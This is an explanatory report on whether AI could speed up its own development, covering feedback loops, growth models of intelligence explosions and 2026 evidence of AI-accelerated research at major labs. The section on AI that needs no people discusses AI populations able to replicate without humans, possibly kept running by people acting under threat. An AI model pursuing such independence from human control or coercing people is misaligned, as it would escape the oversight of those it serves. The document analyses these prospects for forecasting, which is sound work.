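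Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make. The team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for every kilogram of product. But getting all of them would take 45 kilograms for a simple design with 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 for one with the 84 elements that American industry used.

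The suggested "vitamins", or imported parts, included microelectronics, which make up little of a lunar factory's weight. For AI, chips are the most important product, so a system that was 96% closed by weight might still import nearly all the chips its AI runs on.

Information closure seemed easier in 1980 than it has turned out to be. The team estimated that the seed's computers needed about 34 gigabytes of memory, less than an ordinary phone has now, and thought this figure was probably too high. Memory became cheap, but nobody had software that could run a mine and a factory and cope with whatever went wrong. AI might provide that software.

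Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a more practical example. The Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC was about to open an "unmanned" factory in which robots would make other robots. It would still employ 100 supervisors, and 200 once its output had roughly quadrupled. The factory would save a great deal of labour, but it would not reproduce itself, because it would still need these people to run.

### Three feedback loops

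AI could speed up its own development long before it achieved full closure. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) identifies three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, and the additional chips allow more and better AI.

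Researchers at the institute Forethought measure progress in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra chips.

| Loop | Whose work AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI researchers | About 3 months to train a model | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
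| Chip technology | Researchers at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies | Many months to make the new chips | About 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Everyone who builds, supplies and runs chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

By their definition, progress accelerates if each advance takes less time than the last. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough and leave out the effects of regulation and war.

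The software loop is the easiest to start, because the work is all virtual and AI companies can automate their own jobs first. It is also the least likely to keep accelerating, since this depends on how quickly ideas for better software get harder to find. Chip technology has a better record. Davidson and colleagues report that doubling research effort has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. A different measure used by 80,000 Hours gives about two and a half, which would still be enough for acceleration if AI could sustain that rate.

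Chip production is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. If the robots also improve the design, output more than doubles. Mineral shortages could prevent this, though innovation has more than made up for them in the past.

The possible gains are much more speculative than the delays. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI as capable as top human experts will take 10^29 operations to train, while a human brain learns with about 10^24. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10^5-fold gain. They estimate that software could surpass the brain by the remaining factor of 10^7, but acknowledge very wide uncertainty.

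In one scenario they find plausible, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls. Further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and more factories, so significantly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion. This would also change who was in control. One American company might manage a software explosion with chips it already had, but chip technology also depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed new mines, power stations and factories would probably involve China and the Gulf states too.

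### An industrial explosion

Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines, but it can't manufacture more workers. Robots that could do nearly all physical work would remove that limit, because they could build more robots as well as the factories and solar panels to support them. Forethought calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce on their own, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Other estimates are much slower:

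| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy at a typical recent rate | 3% | 23 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model, after 5 years | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Standard growth model with general-purpose robots under $10,000 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| GATE model, after 15 years | 50% | 1.7 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100% | 1 working year |
| Davidson and MacAskill's fast case | Not meaningful over a whole year | 1 week |

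The growth rates for the GATE model and the cheap robots come from 80,000 Hours. GATE starts from AI that can do 10% of economically important tasks.

Fruit flies can double their numbers in less than a week. A fly develops from egg to adult in about seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. However, flies eat fruit and yeast, so other organisms have already captured the energy and made most of the complicated molecules, which the NASA study would call vitamins. A factory that started with sand and sunlight would have to do far more itself. Davidson and colleagues add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that computer chips, which can, may take longer to make.

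A reader commented that a factory powered by solar panels could not double as fast as Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests. The factory can't double until its panels have supplied enough energy to build a second factory and a second set of panels. NASA's seed used about 1.7 megawatts for a working year to make its own weight in machinery. To do this in a week, it would need about 50 times as much power, or a way to make each ton with a fiftieth of the energy.

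That is a good reason to doubt weekly doubling with anything like present technology, but it hardly affects the slower estimates. Even an economy that doubled every two or three years would grow roughly ten times as fast as today's.

### Chips, energy and robots in 2026

None of the physical steps is close to running entirely without people. According to 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of AI computing power roughly doubles each year, but people run the supply chain that produces it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, says that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. In the same piece, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, and that the remaining workers are there largely because they know how to fix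 the machines.

AI data centres use about 1% of electricity. That leaves plenty of room for growth for now, but if their consumption doubled every year, within seven years it would exceed all the electricity generated today. People would have to build power stations at an unprecedented rate, or AI would have to help build them.

Robots are the furthest behind. Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots are made each year, and says they aren't very useful yet. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year. Converting existing factories could be much faster, as when the United States switched car plants to making military aircraft in the Second World War. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world's car factories could produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year, but converting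 them makes little sense until the robots can do the work.

### AI that needs no people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone that would require full closure. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It could begin by making its software more efficient, but eventually it would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations, and repair everything that broke.

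The definition covers what AI systems control as well as what they can do. An AI that knew how to maintain the power grid but had no robots there would not be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole process within a couple of years of becoming able to. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

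Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about physical bodies for AI. Lee thinks that robots break down too often and lack anything like the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control. Six years ago he wrote that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well but still aren't widespread, perhaps because of repair costs and thin profit margins. Cotra thinks that robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving quickly. She also thinks that very capable AI might use something other than robots, such as tiny machines based on biology.

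Lee's best argument is about repair, because it rests on arithmetic. For a robot population to last, each robot must contribute enough work to replace itself before it wears out, including its share of the mining, chipmaking and power generation. Better software would help robots work faster and repair one another, but worn-out motors would still need replacing.

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Cotra replies that AI will probably have learned many of these skills by then, because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is plausible for chip factories, where the profits are large, but less so for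 the thousands of obscure suppliers the factories depend on.

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs, hire people for the rest, and expand. Human labour would then play the same role as the import in the closure example. If people did 1% of the work, the same number of people could support a hundred times as much production, so industry could grow that much without AI becoming self-sufficient.

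Cotra would therefore like someone to map the whole production process and track how many people AI still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, AI would still depend on people, but a small group of volunteers or people acting under threat might be enough to keep it running.

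## When self-improvement would become explosive

If AI did all AI research, progress would keep speeding up only if AI became better at research faster than the remaining problems got harder.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be the ability of the best AI systems, and suppose that the speed of progress depends only on A:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The returns parameter r measures how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. If r is 0, better AI does not speed up progress, and if r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed. In the table, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

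| r | A after 1 year | A after 1.9 years | A after 2 years | Each doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | As long as the last |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | No finite value | 29% less time than the last |

AI improves AI in all three cases, but growth is explosive only in the last. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months, the second five and the third three and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at the two-year mark and passes every finite level before then.

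The date is easy to work out. At ability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times from the starting ability A₀ to infinity gives the blow-up time:

t* = 1/(k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)), for r > 1

With k = 1, A₀ = 1 and r = 1.5, this is 1/0.5, or two years. If r is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity and there is no asymptote.

Explosive growth in this sense can still be slow. With r = 1.1 the asymptote is ten years away, and with r = 1.01 it is a century away. After one year, r = 1.1 gives an ability of 2.9, compared with 2.7 for ordinary exponential growth. A process with r = 0.9 never explodes, but if k were 10 per year, A would reach 1,024 in the first year. Growth over the next few years therefore depends on k as well as r.

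In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares explosive curves to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but fails once the process nears a limit. An explosive curve might likewise fit AI progress for a short time but over a very large range of ability, even if ability never became infinite.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Recent work on r mostly starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, known as semi-endogenous growth theory:

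dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same team achieves only half the percentage growth it did before.

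With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Steady exponential growth requires the number of researchers to keep growing.

AI changes this because better software can increase the number of researchers. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The amount of research labour is then C × A, and substituting this for L gives:

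dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. So r = 1 + λ − β, and progress is explosive when λ is greater than β.

Several authors instead use r for λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done doubles. Both versions of r exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values generally differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the ratio is 2. Below, "returns ratio" means λ/β.

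Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the ratio with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

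Self-improvement could be dramatic at first even if each doubling took longer than the last. If software efficiency initially doubled in a month and the returns ratio were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of 32-fold in about 300 days on fixed hardware. With a ratio of 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the vertical asymptote would be less than three months from the start.

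### Estimates from past research

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research, so economists estimate the returns ratio from human research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite efficiency gains of 28% a year for algorithms in general on large problems. Using data on American programming jobs and computer science degrees, they estimate that research effort grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of 4. They also use estimates by the research group Epoch AI for five narrower fields.

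| Field | Central estimate of the returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation problem) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson think image recognition is the most relevant of the fields Epoch studied, but the estimated ratio for it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They suggest that other techniques, such as fine-tuning a model after its main training, could up to double the ratio. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess for current AI software is therefore about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, while the scenario assumes a fixed amount.

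We can't tell from this range whether progress would be explosive, and its position depends as much on the adjustments as on the measurements. A ratio measured for human researchers might not stay the same with millions of AI researchers working in parallel. Eth and Davidson expect the ratio to eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits.

A newer estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates two kinds of improvement. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI has mastered, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has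 to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli finds a returns ratio of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the corresponding measure of capability. Given the uncertainty in the data, both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations cover only the spread of published estimates. The efficiency ratio is so close to the threshold of 1 that lowering it by about 6% would prevent an explosion in his model.

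The capability figure is probably the weaker of the two. To obtain it, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, then uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly that length is growing. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research that still needs people. But METR's models did badly at designing evaluations and judging arguments, so some fairly short tasks may be among the last AI can do.

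Tadepalli calculates that knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else in the model combined. The estimates he uses for that rate range from about 9% to more than 200% a year.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the threshold in terms an AI company could measure. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the figure for recent models at roughly 9% and think it is rising.

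### Does it matter that ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. His targets include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "recalcitrance" to mean how strongly a system resists attempts to make it more intelligent. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Bostrom supposes that intelligence has doubled every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as systems become more powerful. Thorstad replies that fifty years of enormous hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

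This is a good objection to Bostrom's assumption, but diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's example, progress accelerates even though each doubling needs 50% more papers than the last. Thorstad's conclusion would follow if the difficulty rose faster than the amount of research AI could do. The estimates above don't settle whether it would, so he is right that the growth assumptions need more support.

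It is also hard to say whether intelligence has grown slowly, because the answer depends on how it is measured. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is usually used to rate players. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. Thorstad argues against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defends the idea of a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. That could happen even with a returns ratio below 1, as the 32-fold improvement in 300 days shows.

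Bottlenecks are a better reason to expect an acceleration to end early. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of its software much more than others. This would cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the parts that hold it back. A measurement taken during a spurt could look like the start of an explosion.

### Growth without an asymptote

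With dA/dt = kA^r, growth that outpaces every exponential always reaches an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Consider instead:

dA/dt = A log A

Its solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at all times. A could grow this way if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Kurzweil also preferred this equation, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

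In general, if dA/dt = f(A), there is an asymptote only if f(A) stays above zero from A₀ onward and the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity is finite. Functions such as A log A narrowly fail this condition. They would be only a curiosity if AI improved continuously, since few growth processes would fall so close to the boundary.

But AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, the model helps design a successor, and the company then has to train that successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time", and finds that whether growth has an asymptote depends far more on this time than on how much each round achieves. The table covers the case where ability would pass every finite level if there were infinitely many rounds.

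| Length of successive rounds | Time for infinitely many rounds | Asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months every time | Infinite | No |
| 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6 divided by the round's number) | Infinite | No |
| 6, 5.4, 4.9 months and so on (10% shorter each time) | 5 years | Yes |
| 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on (half as long each time) | 12 months | Yes |

Generation time must approach zero quickly enough that the total time for all rounds is finite. In the second row, rounds become arbitrarily short, but the first million take about seven years, and the total time grows without limit as rounds continue.

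Adding the same small amount to A each round is enough for an asymptote if the rounds get shorter fast enough, but no improvement is large enough to produce one if every round takes six months. An AI that started with an ability of 2 and squared it every six months would reach a number with 309 digits in five years, which is still finite. The equation with r = 1.5 has an asymptote because it assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next.

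In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If AIs working as researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years, they would then think twice as fast and could manage the next doubling in one year. The one after that would take six months, and the whole infinite series would take four years. In practice, new chips take time to make, however quickly someone designs them.

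Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could shorten its own training. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a training run to a third of its length and still train the new model with ten times as much effective computing power. They argue that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But it isn't enough for each run to be shorter than the last. If runs took 60, 45, 37.5, 33.75 days and so on, with the time above 30 days halving each time, they would keep getting shorter but never take less than 30 days.

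Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum length for each round of improvement. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, take only seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes AI capable. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. On one plausible path, ability therefore grows exponentially at a human pace at first. Growth accelerates as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace, until ability levels off near some ceiling.

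An explosion would be hard to recognise while it was happening. If the monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by ten percentage points each month, ability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach a vertical asymptote. But many people who saw growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would conclude that one was coming. We can't tell from a stretch of data what happens later unless we already know the form of the equation. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether each round of improvement was taking less time than the last.

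Progress without an asymptote would not necessarily be safer. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, society would still face a decade's worth of progress every year.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion, which are easily confused with the two singularities. In a type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite on every date, as with A in the equation dA/dt = A log A. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some date, as with A in dA/dt = kA^1.5. These types describe how fast something grows, whereas the first-order and second-order singularities are about what AI can do and who does the research. If AI did all AI research with r = 0.5, there would be a second-order singularity without either type of explosion.

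### Efficiency is not intelligence

In the model that gives r = 1 + λ − β, A is the efficiency of AI, so the explosion is in the amount of research labour, and each AI researcher could be no cleverer than before. Ord calls this an efficiency or labour explosion, and notes that it does not model a real intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

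Treating more researchers as equivalent to better ones is a strong assumption. Tadepalli points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model assumes only that quantity can replace quality within a single task. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by AI that chooses research directions much better than any human, a possibility other forecasters consider important.

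Measuring intelligence directly brings back the problem of scale, which the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. But Ord finds that a logarithmic scale can't remove an asymptote, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. Walsh's objection therefore works against claims that intelligence is growing exponentially, but much less well against claims that it is approaching an asymptote.

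Some changes of scale turn an infinite value into a finite one. Suppose we measure a system by the average time it runs before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Ord thinks METR's time horizon has the same weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system could still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

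An explosion could also affect only some abilities, as Chalmers recognised. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term, with AI solving long-standing problems in mathematics while messier work changes fairly slowly.

### Can researchers do without more chips?

The models discussed so far treat research as labour, so a shortage of chips for experiments could undermine their results. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out this problem.

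How serious it is depends on how easily labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever thinking can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research however much there is of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software alone could cause an explosion, which in the notation used here gives:

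| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β, as before |
| σ equal to 1 | λ times the weight of labour in research > β |
| σ below 1 | β below 0, so ideas would have to get easier to find |

The last condition is so implausible that an elasticity below 1 practically rules out an explosion on fixed hardware.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

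The two versions define computing power differently. In the first, it is the raw amount of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as we would expect if it could easily replace labour. In the second, it is the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, so they probably can't do without it.

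The data are too limited to show which estimate of σ is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. A constant-factor error in the ratio would not change σ, but if the ratio changed over the decade, either estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

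The best argument for the second version is that methods which work on small models may fail on large ones. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that explained a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, and all other changes for a factor of 2.6. If progress on fixed hardware were limited to those other changes, the returns ratio would be about 0.1, and there would be no explosion.

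That may be too pessimistic, because researchers look for methods that suit the computers they expect to have. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found improvements for ever larger models because companies kept building them. If the hardware stopped growing, researchers might find different improvements, although we can't tell from past data how many there are.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the need for experiments might not slow AI progress. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also predict the results of large experiments from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also check each design for bugs and stop a run as soon as they had learned what they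 needed.

The first of these replies is weaker than it looks, because a company that uses better software to build a more powerful model also needs more effective computing power for each experiment at the new frontier. Whitfill and Wu therefore find that better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. Predicting the results of large experiments from small ones is a better reply, but the method would have to keep improving. A fixed thousandfold reduction in the computing power needed would increase the number of useful experiments only once, and the same bottleneck would remain.

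Even if the need for experiments prevents an explosion, research could speed up considerably before reaching a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a research note from Forethought, considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83 between labour and computing power. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This limit is sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 32 for σ ≈ 0.83 but only 2 for σ = 0.5.

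There is some historical reason to doubt that raw computing power and labour are strong complements. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, a shortage of researchers should have slowed progress severely by now, and it hasn't. This is much weaker evidence about frontier-sized experiments, because the models grew along with the computing power.

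Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the dispute rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. An AI company could test the main assumption directly by randomly giving some teams more researchers and others more computing power, and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour in place of human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

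## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

To show that a second-order singularity had begun, someone would have to measure how much AI research happens without people, how much AI changes the pace of progress, and whether each better system speeds up the work more than the last one did. AI companies published many figures in the autumn of 2026, mostly about how the work is divided between people and AI. They published much less about AI's effect on the pace of progress, and hardly anything about whether the gains compound.

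### Why AI-written code is weak evidence

Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a day and then adopts an AI system that writes another 9,000. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the people write as much as before. The extra code might double the team's progress, or it might mostly produce charts that are of little use.

Even automating all coding might speed up AI research only modestly. If researchers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI did all of it instantly, they would finish their work about 1.4 times as fast, and their other tasks would then take up all their time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks.

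Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

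In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant it in Ord's broad sense, which includes AI that merely helps human researchers, or the situation may have changed since October. A measured index is better evidence of the pace than a remark in an interview, but it can go out of date within weeks.

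### What OpenAI's agents do alone

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, the company's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Running time is a poor measure of how much work the agents did, because an agent can waste a whole day on a mistake or finish a week's work in an hour.

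Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

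Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all AI research. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the results and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Those probably included a lot of work that depends on judgment, so the success rate across all research is likely to be lower. But the improvement since March could be larger than it looks if researchers now give agents harder tasks.

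Agents with a 46% success rate are also far from able to do research alone. If a project had four such tasks with independent chances of success, agents would complete all four without help only about 4% of the time. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

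OpenAI's researchers clearly find the agents useful. The median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in the November report, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company also had more computing power, so we can't tell how many of the extra experiments were due to AI. OpenAI thinks agents are speeding up its research meaningfully, though probably by less than these figures might suggest.

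### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The best evidence of a faster pace comes from a study of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

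The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

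METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old pace.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR takes no payment for its assessments and could freely publish its main conclusions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's team had not expected much acceleration. This makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for the result, but doesn't confirm the figure.

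METR's estimate also applies mainly to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were much weaker at work requiring judgment, such as designing useful evaluations, so Anthropic's progress on such work may not have doubled.

AI isn't doing the research alone. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", but that AI was improving parts of its successors with increasing autonomy. A year later, METR found that AI still could not make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) add that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

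### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to account for half of it. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Software research needs labour and computing power for experiments. If its speed is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, tripling that speed with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour.

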